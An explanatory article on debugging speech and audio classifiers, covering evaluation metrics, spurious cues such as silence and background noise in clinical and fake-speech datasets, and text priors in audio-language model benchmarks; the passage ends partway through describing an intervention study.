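# Debugging speech and audio classifiers: finding out why a model mislabels a recording

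## How does a speech classifier work, and what does its test score measure?

A speech classifier assigns a recording one label from a fixed list. The label may be the word someone spoke, the language, the speaker's emotion, or whether a voice is genuine or synthetic. Nearly all current speech classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers test a classifier on labelled recordings kept out of training, called a test set, and report how often its output matches the label. Debugging begins with the recordings where the output and label differ. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) defines debugging deep learning models as identifying and fixing errors in a model's architecture, behaviour or training data.

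In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019), Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues trained a spoken-command classifier that labelled 82.75% of its test set correctly, then asked why it failed on the rest. Their classifier is simple enough to follow from input to output.

### From sound to label

The recordings come from version 0.02 of Speech Commands, a public dataset that Google released in 2018. It holds 105,829 recordings of 35 English words by 2,618 speakers, each a second long or less. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes how they were collected. Volunteers opened a web page that showed one random word at a time and recorded 1.5 seconds through a phone or laptop microphone. Software deleted very quiet clips and kept only the loudest second of each remaining clip. Each clip then went to only one paid worker, who typed the word they heard, and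 Warden discarded the clips where the answer did not match the word on the screen. Warden included some words because they are hard to tell apart from others, such as "tree", which sounds like "three".

A one-second recording of the word "three" reaches the computer as a waveform, a row of about 16,000 numbers representing the microphone's signal. Most classifiers first turn the waveform into a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness. *SNAP-UQ* (2025), a paper on classifiers for very small devices, uses a typical method. It takes a 25-millisecond slice of the waveform every 10 milliseconds and measures the energy of each slice in 40 frequency bands, which turns one second of sound into a grid of roughly 98 by 40 numbers. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, following the mel scale, which approximates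 how people hear pitch, so the grid is called a mel spectrogram. *Representation-Regularized Convolutional Audio Transformer for Audio Understanding* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 bands. The choice matters because faint sounds, such as the hiss of the "th" in "three", can be lost in the grid, and no later step can restore them.

Soomro and colleagues passed the mel spectrogram to a convolutional network. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, so that a filter gives a high value wherever its pattern occurs, for example at the onset of a vowel. The next layer applies filters to those values and so covers longer stretches of sound. The last layer produces one raw score per word, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

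p(word i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If "tree" has a logit of 4.0, "three" 3.5 and "two" 1.0, and these are the only labels, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The classifier wrongly outputs "tree". The probabilities of the available labels always add up to one, so a classifier with 35 words and no label for silence will label a cough as one of those words.

The weights start as random numbers. During training, the computer calculates a loss for each recording, usually −log p(correct word), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one pass through the training recordings, and Soomro and colleagues trained for 50 epochs.

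Many newer systems replace the small convolutional network with a speech encoder, a large network that turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers). One widely used encoder is wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues trained on unlabelled speech (*wav2vec 2.0*, 2020). It turns the raw waveform into one vector about every 20 milliseconds. During training, they hid about half of the time steps, and the network had to pick the true content of each gap from a set that also held 100 false candidates. A developer then adds a single layer that maps the vectors to labels, and trains on a much smaller labelled set. In *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models*, Dinkel, Zhou and colleagues (2026) froze each competing encoder and trained only a small connecting layer and a language model behind it, on tasks that included Speech Commands. They note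 that most leading audio language models rely on a few encoders, mainly ones based on OpenAI's Whisper. An error in such a system may come from a part that its user never trained.

### What the scores count

An aggregate metric is one number that summarises a model's performance over a whole test set. The simplest is accuracy, the share of recordings the model labels correctly. For example, 8,275 correct out of 10,000 is an accuracy of 82.75%. Accuracy doesn't show which recordings the model got wrong, which words they contained, or how close the second-best label's score was to the top score.

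Accuracy also depends on the list of labels. In *A neural attention model for speech command recognition* (2018), de Andrade, Leo and colleagues trained one network design for several tasks on the second version of Speech Commands. It reached 99.4% when it only had to tell "left" and "right" from each other and from everything else, 96.9% with twelve labels, and 93.9% on all 35 words. Accuracy depends even more on the form of the test. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021) points out that the words in this dataset are about equally frequent and that every clip is certain to contain one, neither of which is true for a device listening in a kitchen. Warden's baseline network scored 88.2% on isolated clips with twelve labels, but in a continuous stream of audio it identified 46% of the words correctly.

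A confusion matrix keeps more detail. It is a table with a row for each true label and a column for each output. Here is an invented one for 1,000 recordings, with 33 of the words merged into one class:

| True word | Output "tree" | Output "three" | Output other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tree" (100) | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| "three" (200) | 15 | 180 | 5 |
| other (700) | 5 | 10 | 685 |

The accuracy is 92.5%, yet the classifier mislabels 40 of the 100 recordings of "tree". The confusion matrix counts the recordings in each cell but doesn't show how they differ from one another.

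The F1 score summarises the classifier's performance on one class. Precision is the share of "tree" outputs that are right, 60 of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of "tree" recordings that the classifier labelled "tree", 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. It does not show whether precision or recall is low, or which labels the classifier gave to the 40 "tree" recordings it missed.

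Some tasks have only two answers, such as whether a clip contains a wake word. The classifier gives each clip a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the device responds. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all thresholds, including ones no product would use. The curve plots the share of wake words accepted against the share of other sounds accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random wake word scores higher than a random other sound. If two wake words score 0.9 and 0.4 and two other sounds score 0.6 and 0.1, the wake word scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

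The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wake words rejected equals the share of other sounds accepted. If that threshold rejects 5 of 100 wake words and accepts 50 of 1,000 other sounds, the equal error rate is 5%. It doesn't measure performance at the threshold a developer chooses, which is often much stricter about false alarms. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Sequential Confusion Error in Speech Command Recognition*, therefore fixed the false alarm rate at 0.01 and counted the commands their system missed separately from the commands it confused with each other. Their training method cut the misses by 33.7% and the confusions by 18.28%, a difference that one combined score would not have shown.

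Systems that transcribe whole sentences are scored by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "turn the light off" and the system writes "turn light on", it has dropped "the" and replaced "off" with "on", so the rate is 2/4, or 50%. The two errors count equally, even though only the second reverses the meaning of the command.

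### Cues, shortcuts and other causes of a wrong label

All of these metrics compare outputs with labels, so they don't show what in the sound led to the output. A cue is any property of a recording that a model uses to assign a label, such as the hiss at the start of "six", the pitch of the voice, or the hum of a refrigerator. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't part of what the task's designers want to measure.

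*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that the task's designers don't count as relevant. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its output on such a correlation. Whether hum is a shortcut therefore depends on the task; for a classifier of rooms, it might be good evidence. The survey separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. People may really say "stop" more loudly than "seven", for example. Data collection could have created a correlation in Speech Commands, because Warden added "backward", "forward", "follow" and "learn" only in the second version. If the later volunteers used different microphones, the sound of the microphone would help to predict those four words.

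Preparing the data can also add shortcuts. Many recordings are shorter than a second, and padding them with zeros would add a stretch of perfect silence to those clips, which is why *SNAP-UQ*'s recipe fills the gap with mirrored sound. In the twelve-label version of the task, the examples of "silence" are slices of a few long noise files. *Enhancing Synthetic Training Data for Speech Commands* (2024) warns that the same slice can land in both the training set and the test set, so it leaves the class out. A network that had memorised the noise files would score well on that class.

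Training does nothing to rule shortcuts out, since the loss depends only on whether the label comes out right. A shortcut raises the test score as long as the test set contains the same correlation. It produces a wrong label when a recording breaks the pattern, and it is then one of several possible causes:

- The reference label is wrong and the classifier is right. One listener per clip lets some mistakes through. The builders of *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished, estimate that 97.1% of their test labels are correct. The estimate rests on one listener's check of 197 clips, and three of that listener's own verdicts were wrong.
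- Nobody could make out the word. LatticeFlow's *Finding and Managing Audio Anomalies*, a case study by a company that sells data-diagnosis software, reports groups of near-silent, cut-off and noisy clips among the recordings of "house". It gives accuracy drops of 87%, 40% and more than 20% for them.
- The words sound alike. "Three" and "tree" differ in one consonant.
- The speaker or the recording condition is rare in the training data, such as an unusual accent or a poor microphone. Soomro and colleagues suspected differences between speakers. Warden asked volunteers for no personal details, so the files carry a speaker number but neither gender nor ethnicity.
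- The classifier relies on a shortcut that fails on this recording.
- Something went wrong in training. The developer may have stopped too early, chosen a network that is too small, or computed the spectrograms differently for training and for testing.

Results from other systems on the same dataset slightly narrow the possible causes of the 17.25% error rate. The small network of de Andrade and colleagues reached 93.9% accuracy on the same 35 words a year earlier. In Han and colleagues' comparison, most systems score about 98% and the best scores 98.9%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Soomro and colleagues do not state how they divided the recordings. *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) uses 11,005 test recordings, and a 17.25% error rate on that set would be about 1,900 errors.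 If other networks match the reference labels on 98% of such a test set, wrong labels and unrecognizable audio probably explain only a few hundred of those errors. The rest are recordings that a better classifier gets right, which still leaves four possible causes on the list.

A confusion matrix does not show why a classifier mislabeled a recording, because different causes can put the same recordings in the same cell. Consider the 35 recordings of "tree" in the invented table that the network labeled "three". The worker who checked them may have misheard "three" as "tree". The recordings may have started late and lost the "t". The speakers' accents may make the two words sound alike. The dataset has 3,727 recordings of "three" and only 1,759 of "tree", so the network may favor the more common word when the evidence is weak. The network may also have learned to associate "three" with a background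 noise that accompanied it in training.

Published confusion matrices also show which words a network confuses without showing why. De Andrade and colleagues found that their network often confused "three" with "tree" and "no" with "down", with an accuracy of about 90% on those words. They offered two reasons for the first pair, that the words are similar and that some non-native speakers have difficulty with "th", and their matrix is consistent with both. *Temporal Feedback Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Speech Command Recognition* (2019) reports a network that mistook "learn" for "left" or "nine", and "follow" for "forward". A second network with a changed design made half as many of these errors, which showed that similar pronunciation was not the whole explanation.

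### Why there is no faulty line

When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can step through it to find the instruction that doesn't do what its author intended, and then rewrite it. In a trained network, every instruction may work as intended even when the label is wrong. The code multiplies, adds and applies the softmax in the same way for every recording, and the weights determine the label. The small network of de Andrade and colleagues has 202,000 weights, and the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 has 95 million. Training, rather than a programmer, set these weights by adjusting them repeatedly in response to all the recordings, and a single output depends on a great many of them. Changing a weight to correct the label of one recording of "tree" will also shift the scores of other recordings.

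The code around the network can contain ordinary bugs, such as a mismatch in spectrogram settings, that can be fixed by correcting a line. For the network itself, Spinner and colleagues observe that there is often no definite connection between an error and its source. A developer may have to combine several kinds of evidence: outputs on single recordings, patterns over the whole dataset, the learning curve from training, and the values inside the network.

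## Can a model score well by using the wrong cue?

Suppose a hospital records 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people (controls) to train a classifier that detects an illness from speech. Most of the patients sat in a room with a humming ventilator, so 95% of their recordings contain the hum, but only 5% of the controls' recordings do. A classifier that outputs "ill" when it detects the hum and "healthy" otherwise labels 950 patients and 950 controls correctly, an accuracy of 95%. If the developers set aside a random fifth of the recordings as a test set, the hum will be about as common in each group as before, so the accuracy will again be about 95%.

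In a clinic where hum and illness are unrelated, the same classifier is useless. If a share h of all recordings contains hum, it labels a share h of the patients and a share 1 − h of the controls correctly. With equal numbers of patients and controls, its accuracy is (h + 1 − h)/2, which is 50% for any h.

No test set from the original hospital can expose this, because the correlation is as strong there as it was in training. A larger test set only makes the 95% estimate more precise. Keeping all of a speaker's recordings on one side of the split, as developers often do, doesn't help either, because the hum comes from the room, not the speaker.

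The classifier may have learned something real about speech and still follow the hum. Suppose that slurred consonants indicate the illness correctly 80% of the time, independently of the hum. Hum multiplies the odds of illness by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and clear consonants divide them by 0.80/0.20 = 4, so a recording with both still has odds of 4.75 to 1 in favour of illness. Even a classifier that weighs the two cues perfectly will follow the hum whenever they disagree, so its accuracy is also 95% in the hospital and 50% in the clinic.

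### Clever Hans and partial-input tests

Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* (1907) that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% when nobody present knew it. When Hans wore large blinders, he was right in 89% of trials if he could see the questioner and 6% if he couldn't. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that the questioner made involuntarily when the taps reached the right number. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to count.

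A partial-input test checks whether a model can score well without the evidence it is supposed to use. The tester removes that evidence, trains or tests a model on what remains, and compares the score with guessing. For an illness classifier, the tester cuts out the speech and keeps the silences. For a spoken-command classifier, the tester could keep only the part of each clip before the word begins. With 35 possible words, guessing gives an accuracy of about 3%, so a much higher score would mean that the room or the microphone helps to predict the word.

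### Silence in the Pitt corpus

The best-known example in speech comes from the Pitt corpus, which contains recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease describing the same picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) counted 543 papers that cite the corpus. They used the time stamps in its transcripts to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silences. They then trained wav2vec 2.0 encoders to tell patients from controls, using one recording per person so that nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. For comparison, they repeated the work on Mandarin recordings of the same picture task, made with participants recruited at a Shanghai hospital.

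They also cleaned both corpora and trained again. The cleaning software estimated the steady background level in each frequency band and suppressed the sound below it, then scaled all recordings to the same peak volume. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Input for training and test | Pitt | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin | Mandarin, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2 | 82 | 81 | 80.7 |
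| Participant's speech | 90.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Silence | 98.9 | 63.1 | 57.3 | 58.8 |

On the original Pitt recordings, silence alone gave higher accuracy than the whole recording. After cleaning, the model scored about 63% on silence. A classifier that always output "Alzheimer's" would score the same, because 168 of the Pitt participants in the study had Alzheimer's and 99 did not. In the Mandarin corpus, silence never gave higher accuracy than always outputting the same label.

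Cleaning lowered accuracy on whole Pitt recordings by 15 points to 82%, which gives a rough measure of how much the background had contributed. The same method reached similar accuracies, 80.7% and 77.7%, on two cleaned selections from the corpus that the organisers of research competitions had distributed in 2020 and 2021. Cleaning probably did little damage to the speech itself, since it changed none of the Mandarin scores by more than 1.5 points.

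The cleaning removed both steady noise and differences in volume, so it is not clear which the model had used. The difference between the groups was clear enough for a much simpler classifier to detect. When Liu and colleagues gave it 6,373 standard acoustic measurements from the silences, it scored 87.6% on Pitt and 55.5% on the Mandarin corpus.

Training on silence shows that the data contain a shortcut, but a model trained on speech may not use it, because speech gives the model other evidence to learn from. Liu and colleagues tested this separately by training a model only on the participants' speech and testing it only on the interviewers' speech, with the participant's diagnosis as the correct label. Accuracy was 83.1% on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin corpus.

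The interviewers were not the patients, so the Pitt model must have relied on something that the two voices in a recording share. The background is the obvious candidate. Interviewers may also speak differently to people with dementia, for example by prompting them more, but they presumably do so in Shanghai as well, and the score there was only slightly better than always giving the same answer. The Pitt model scored 98.1% on the participants' own speech, so it may also have used cues in the patients' voices, which the interviewer test can't rule out.

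### Other clinical recordings

Two years earlier, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi had found the same problem in recordings of dysarthria, a disorder in which poor muscle control impairs speech (*On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, 2022). They trained seven kinds of classifier separately on the speech, the non-speech segments and the whole recordings of two corpora. On UA-Speech, all seven did at least as well on the non-speech segments as on the speech. A support vector machine given a short statistical summary of the spectrum scored 81.0% on the speech and 100% on the non-speech segments.

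On TORGO, the same classifier scored 88.9% on non-speech but only 57.8% on whole recordings. The non-speech contained a strong shortcut, but the classifier trained on whole recordings benefited little from it, perhaps because the speech masked the background in the averaged measurements. A high score on non-speech therefore can't replace testing the model a developer intends to use.

A low score on silence is also weak evidence that a dataset is free of misleading cues. Schu and colleagues got 57.8% on TORGO's non-speech segments using a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder followed by a small network. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) later passed wav2vec 2.0 vectors from the same corpus to a classifier made of decision trees and got an F1 score of 0.90 on silence. The two studies split the speakers differently and used different metrics, but the gap is large enough to suggest that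 the small network missed a cue.

Jouaiti and Ma audited five clinical corpora in this way. They detected the non-speech parts with software, joined them together, and trained on about 80% of the speakers. They reported a weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. These are their results with wav2vec 2.0 vectors:

| Corpus | What the classifier predicts | Speakers | Whole recording | Silence | Silence, denoised |
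|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The results in the tables are more mixed than the abstract, which describes silence as frequently matching or beating full audio "across all datasets". Jouaiti and Ma tried three sets of features on each of five corpora, which makes 15 comparisons on the original audio. Silence did at least as well as the whole recording in eight of them, all on TORGO, DAIC-WOZ and UCLASS, and in none on the two Parkinson's corpora.

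Even some of those eight are hard to interpret. Only 66 of the 275 people in DAIC-WOZ were depressed. A classifier that always output "not depressed" would have an F1 of 0.86 on the non-depressed class and 0 on the depressed class, for a weighted F1 of about 0.66. With one set of features, the scores were 0.66 on whole recordings and 0.67 on silence, which matched because neither was any better than a constant answer.

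UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma used it to predict where a recording was made. The score of 0.89 shows that a model can identify the site from silence. A model could use this as a shortcut to a diagnosis only if the patients and controls in its corpus were recorded at different sites.

The small corpora give unstable results. TORGO's test set, a fifth of its speakers, has only three people, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 means very little. The MDVR-KCL test set has seven or eight speakers. With one set of features, denoising raised the score on MDVR-KCL's silences from 0.52 to 0.87, whereas it had removed nearly all the signal from Pitt's silences. Chance seems as plausible as any other explanation for the increase.

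Jouaiti and Ma also tried to find out how the model could tell TORGO's speakers apart. An attribution method, which scores how much each measurement contributed to the output, pointed to loudness, a plausible cue because it depends on the microphone's position and settings. But when they equalised the loudness of the recordings, the score on silence was still 0.92. They acknowledge that their audit does not identify the source of the cues.

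### Could silence contain real signs of illness?

A patient's silences can contain signs of a medical condition. People with Alzheimer's disease may pause longer while they search for a word, and dysarthria can affect breathing. If a classifier picks up these signs, a high score on silence would reflect the patient's condition rather than a fault in the dataset.

The objection is weak for the Pitt corpus. Liu and colleagues joined all the silences in a recording into one piece and did not give the model their durations, which removed most of the information about pauses. Some of it may have remained, because a recording with many short pauses has more joins than one with a few long ones. The sound of breathing certainly remained. But when people with the same disease did the same task in Mandarin, their silences showed no measurable sign of the disease, though that test used only 65 recordings.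 Breathing also can't easily explain how a model could infer a patient's diagnosis from the interviewer's voice.

The objection is stronger for dysarthria. Schu and colleagues support their explanation with estimates of the signal-to-noise ratio, the level of speech relative to the background. In UA-Speech it averaged 3.7 decibels for controls and −7.6 for patients, and in TORGO 2.1 and −4.0. They read this as a difference in recording conditions, but a patient who speaks softly would also have a lower ratio, even in the same room. Their example spectrograms do show more background noise in the patients' recordings, but there is only one pair from each corpus.

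The supposed silence can also contain speech. *Interpretable Deep Learning Model for the Detection and Reconstruction of Dysarthric Speech* (2019) reports that detecting unvoiced periods is only 85% accurate, and that removing silence is very inaccurate for patients who are hard to understand. If the software mistakes slurred speech for silence, the patients' "silence" contains disordered speech. Pfungst had a similar problem with blinders that were too small. In 39 of 108 trials he couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and the horse was right in 72% of those. If he had counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, he would have concluded that Hans needed no visual cue.

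It is still unclear why silence is predictive in Neurovoz. According to its protocol, all participants were recorded in the same environment with the same equipment, yet classifying the silent segments gave an F1 of 0.65 on two classes of nearly equal size. The recording conditions may have differed, or the segments may have contained breaths and scraps of speech. An interviewer test like the one on Pitt, or silence recorded before the participant enters the room, would help distinguish these explanations.

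### When the cue is in the voice itself

Cutting a recording apart works only if the suspected cue and the intended evidence occur at different moments. A blocked nose or a hoarse throat changes the voice throughout the recording. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers to detect the infection from coughs and speech. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found 93 such papers, 44 of which reported an AUC or F1 above 0.90. It was unclear whether the classifiers detected the virus or only the symptoms that had led people to take a test.

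Coppock and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 people in England who had laboratory test results, 23,514 of them positive. Each person coughed, exhaled sharply and read the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". Their best model had an AUC of 0.846 on the sentence when the data was split at random, while guessing would give 0.5.

Many participants came from the national testing service, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. Recruiting this way strengthens the correlation between symptoms and infection, which was 0.66 among people recruited this way, compared with 0.15 in a simulated general population with 2% infected. A random test set drawn from the same data has the same link, just as the hospital's test set contained the hum.

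Coppock and colleagues built a matched test set to break the link. They sorted people into groups with the same gender, ten-year age band, recruitment channel and answers to six questions about symptoms and asthma. From each group they took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, 907 of each in total, so having a cough did not help predict infection within a group. The AUC fell to 0.619. Training on matched data as well raised it only to 0.635.

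Unlike hum, a cough is caused by the disease, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. Coppock and colleagues wanted a test that adds something to a questionnaire. In a test set built to resemble the general population, a model using questionnaire answers and demographic data had an AUC of 0.757, the audio model 0.733, and a combination of the two 0.787. The audio added information, but very little for the effort of recording it. The questionnaire also did better than the audio on a separate dataset that Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) had collected through a phone app for *Sounds of COVID-19*.

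Matching removes only the differences that someone has measured. To test whether unmeasured differences, such as the recording environment, explained the remaining AUC, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's acoustic measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person. This should remove any trace of the virus. The AUC of a simpler model fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. They regard this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the groups differed in some unmeasured way.

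Other work on COVID-19 audio supports this. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* reports that performance dropped markedly when researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. The strongest counterexample is *SympCoughNet*, a 2025 cough classifier with an AUC of 0.79 among people who reported a new continuous cough and 0.85 among those who reported any cough. Both figures are well above 0.62 but well below its AUC of 0.94 for men and 0.95 for women, so symptoms probably account for part of the overall score. Grouping people by one symptom at a time still leaves differences in age and other symptoms, which matching removes together.

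### Audio-language models without audio

An audio-language model takes a recording and a written question about it, and replies in text. Most benchmarks for these models are multiple choice. The model is meant to answer from the recording, so the partial-input test is to ask the question without it. Some questions are trivial even then, such as one in the MMAU benchmark that asks for the source of "the moo sound".

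Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight models on three benchmarks with and without audio. They define the text-prior rate as

R = accuracy without audio / accuracy with audio

Without the audio, the models kept an average of 65.1% of their score on MMAU, 60.5% on MMAR and 72.1% on MMAU-Pro. The share varied widely between models. On MMAU, Audio-Flamingo-3 kept 81.2% of its score, while DeSTA-2.5 kept 43.1% and did barely better than guessing.

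The rate overstates the problem because it counts correct guesses as part of the text prior. With four options, guessing alone gets 25% right. On MMAU, average accuracy was 68.6% with audio and 44.6% without. Subtracting 25 points from each leaves 43.6 and 19.6, so the models kept 45% of their above-chance accuracy without audio. The same calculation gives 29% for MMAR and 42% for MMAU-Pro. These shares are still substantial for benchmarks meant to measure listening.

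The text prior was weaker for speech than for some other sounds. Removing the audio lowered the models' scores by 25 to 28 points on the speech questions, but by only 2.9 points on the questions about environmental sounds in MMAU-Pro.

Foo and colleagues also cut the recordings into two to five equal parts and tested models on each part separately. Of the questions that a model answered correctly only with audio, there were 3.0 to 4.2% that it could not answer from any single part. They conclude that the benchmarks rarely require a model to combine information across a recording. That may be right, but their criterion is lenient, because it counts a question as answerable from a single part if the model is right on any one of them. A model that guessed independently on five parts, with four options each time, would be right at least once 76% of the time.

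Some researchers replace the recording with silence instead of leaving it out. Silence is a poor substitute for no audio because the encoder still turns 30 seconds of it into a long series of vectors, which the language model processes along with the question. Foo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which silence changed models' answers even on tasks that needed no audio. A low score with silence may therefore reflect the effect of the silence itself as well as the missing information.

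A model tested without the audio may refuse to answer, which can make the text seem less revealing than it is. López, Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave three text-only models the questions from *ESCUCHA*, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about Spanish recordings, without the audio and without telling them to guess. One scored 41.0%, against 23.05% for random answers. Another, Gemma-4-31B, scored only 23.8%, but it refused 53% of the questions, and each refusal counted as an error. It was right on about half of the questions it did answer. A tester who wants to know how much the text reveals should therefore require an answer to every question, or at least report refusals separately.

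Text priors also affect how progress is measured. Developers often train a finished audio-language model further on questions with known answers, which is called post-training, and report the gain on a benchmark. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, measured such gains with real recordings and with silence of the same length. In their largest case, they trained Qwen2-Audio by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the reference. Its accuracy on the MMAU benchmark rose by 14.8 points with real audio and 11.2 points with silence.

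They then repeated the post-training with every recording replaced by silence. The resulting model still gained 7.6 points when tested on real audio, about half of the original improvement. On MMAR, training on silence produced a gain of 2.1 points, compared with 7.2 originally.

Part of the gain came from learning the format of the test. Post-training reduced the share of Qwen2-Audio's MMAU answers that were not among the options from 17.2% to 7.6%. When Chen and colleagues removed the options and let the model answer freely, the gain shrank from 14.8 points to 2.3. Removing the options from training as well did not restore the gain. In one example, the post-trained model heard someone whistling a nursery rhyme and correctly chose "Mary Had a Little Lamb" from four options, but it chose the same answer when given silence instead. Without the options, it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little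 Star".

Chen and colleagues used silence rather than leaving out the audio, which could have affected their scores, but they compared each model before and after post-training under the same silence, so any disturbance that affects both equally cancels out. Their count of individual questions is a better reason for caution. They traced 122 MMAU questions that Qwen2-Audio got wrong before post-training and right afterwards, leaving out those that the original model could answer under the altered conditions. With silence, the post-trained model got 69 of the 122 wrong again. So the recording did make a difference for more than half of these corrections, though in 62 of the 69 cases the model also needed the list of options.

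## How can altered recordings show which cue a model uses?

To test whether a trained model relies on a suspected shortcut, a tester can change one property of the recordings and see whether the outputs change. Researchers call this controlled change an intervention. If the developers of the spoken-command classifier suspected that it associates a background hum with "three", they could mix the hum into recordings of "tree" and count how many labels change to "three". The speaker, the word and the network's weights stay the same, so only the hum, or a side effect of mixing it in, can have changed the labels.

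The result is informative only if the edit changes the suspected cue and leaves the intended evidence intact. Fake-speech detection is a well-studied case, because models can use the silences in a widely used dataset as a shortcut.

### Silence at the edges of fake speech

A fake-speech detector labels a recording as genuine or fake. Fakes come from text-to-speech systems, which turn writing into speech, and from voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another. ASVspoof is a series of public competitions for such detectors. Its 2019 dataset has fakes from six systems in the training set and from thirteen in the test set, eleven of which are not in the training set.

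Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found that genuine recordings in this dataset begin and end with longer silences than many of the fakes. Text-to-speech systems usually don't produce these silences because their developers trim them from the training data. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured a median opening silence of 0.77 seconds in the genuine test recordings and 0.05 seconds in the fakes.

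Müller and colleagues first trained a small network on only the length of the opening silence. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained a larger network on unaltered recordings. Trimming the silence from both ends of the test recordings raised this network's equal error rate from 7.35% to 35.32%.

The two ends of a recording matter far more than the pauses between words. The overview of the next competition, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), reports the detection cost (lower is better) of one baseline detector. Trimming the pauses raised it from 0.426 to 0.471, while trimming the two ends raised it to 0.908.

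Trimming a silence removes two possible cues, its length and its sound, which may include room noise and breathing. Müller and colleagues regard only the uneven length as a fault in the dataset. They consider the sound legitimate evidence, since a synthesizer is unlikely to imitate it perfectly. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), however, notes that some synthesizers output exact zeros where a real recording has room tone, and it treats that difference as a shortcut too.

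Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, tested the length of silences separately from their sound. When they scored each recording only by the share of it that was silent, the equal error rate was below 0.5% for four of the text-to-speech systems in the test set, but about 46 to 47% for the three voice-conversion systems, which keep the original speaker's pauses. They then replaced the silences with zeros in training and testing, which preserved their length but not their sound. The equal error rate of one network rose from 1.14% to 3.44%, so the sound had helped as well, mainly against voice conversion.

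### Two conditions for a shortcut

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, set out what would count as evidence of a shortcut. They start with a diagram of the causes that shape a recording:

- Intrinsic artifacts (Z) are marks of synthesis itself, such as phase errors from the component that generates the waveform.
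- Idiosyncratic artifacts (C_d) come from choices in a particular production pipeline, such as trimming the edges or scaling every file to the same peak.
- Exogenous factors (C_i), such as a telephone line or an audio codec, affect genuine and fake recordings alike.

A good detector would respond only to Z. A detector has a shortcut dependency on C_d if C_d is statistically associated with the label in the training data and its internal representation still varies with C_d when Z stays constant.

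The data alone can establish the association. Rubio and colleagues measured eleven properties of each recording and compared their distributions in genuine and fake speech, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 80% of genuine recordings and 20% of fakes had a long opening silence, it would be 0.28. In the 2019 data, the measures of silence separated the classes strongly in both the training and test sets, so silence seemed the most likely cue. The same measures barely separated the classes in the test set of ASVspoof 5, a later dataset whose organisers had trimmed the silences. Measures of signal quality hardly differed between the classes in any of the datasets.

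Rubio and colleagues altered the test recordings in thirteen ways to find out whether detectors used the suspected cues. They added four seconds of zeros or white noise to the start or end, removed frequency bands, halved the sampling rate, added noise throughout, or changed the peak level. They made each change once to only the fakes and once to all the recordings.

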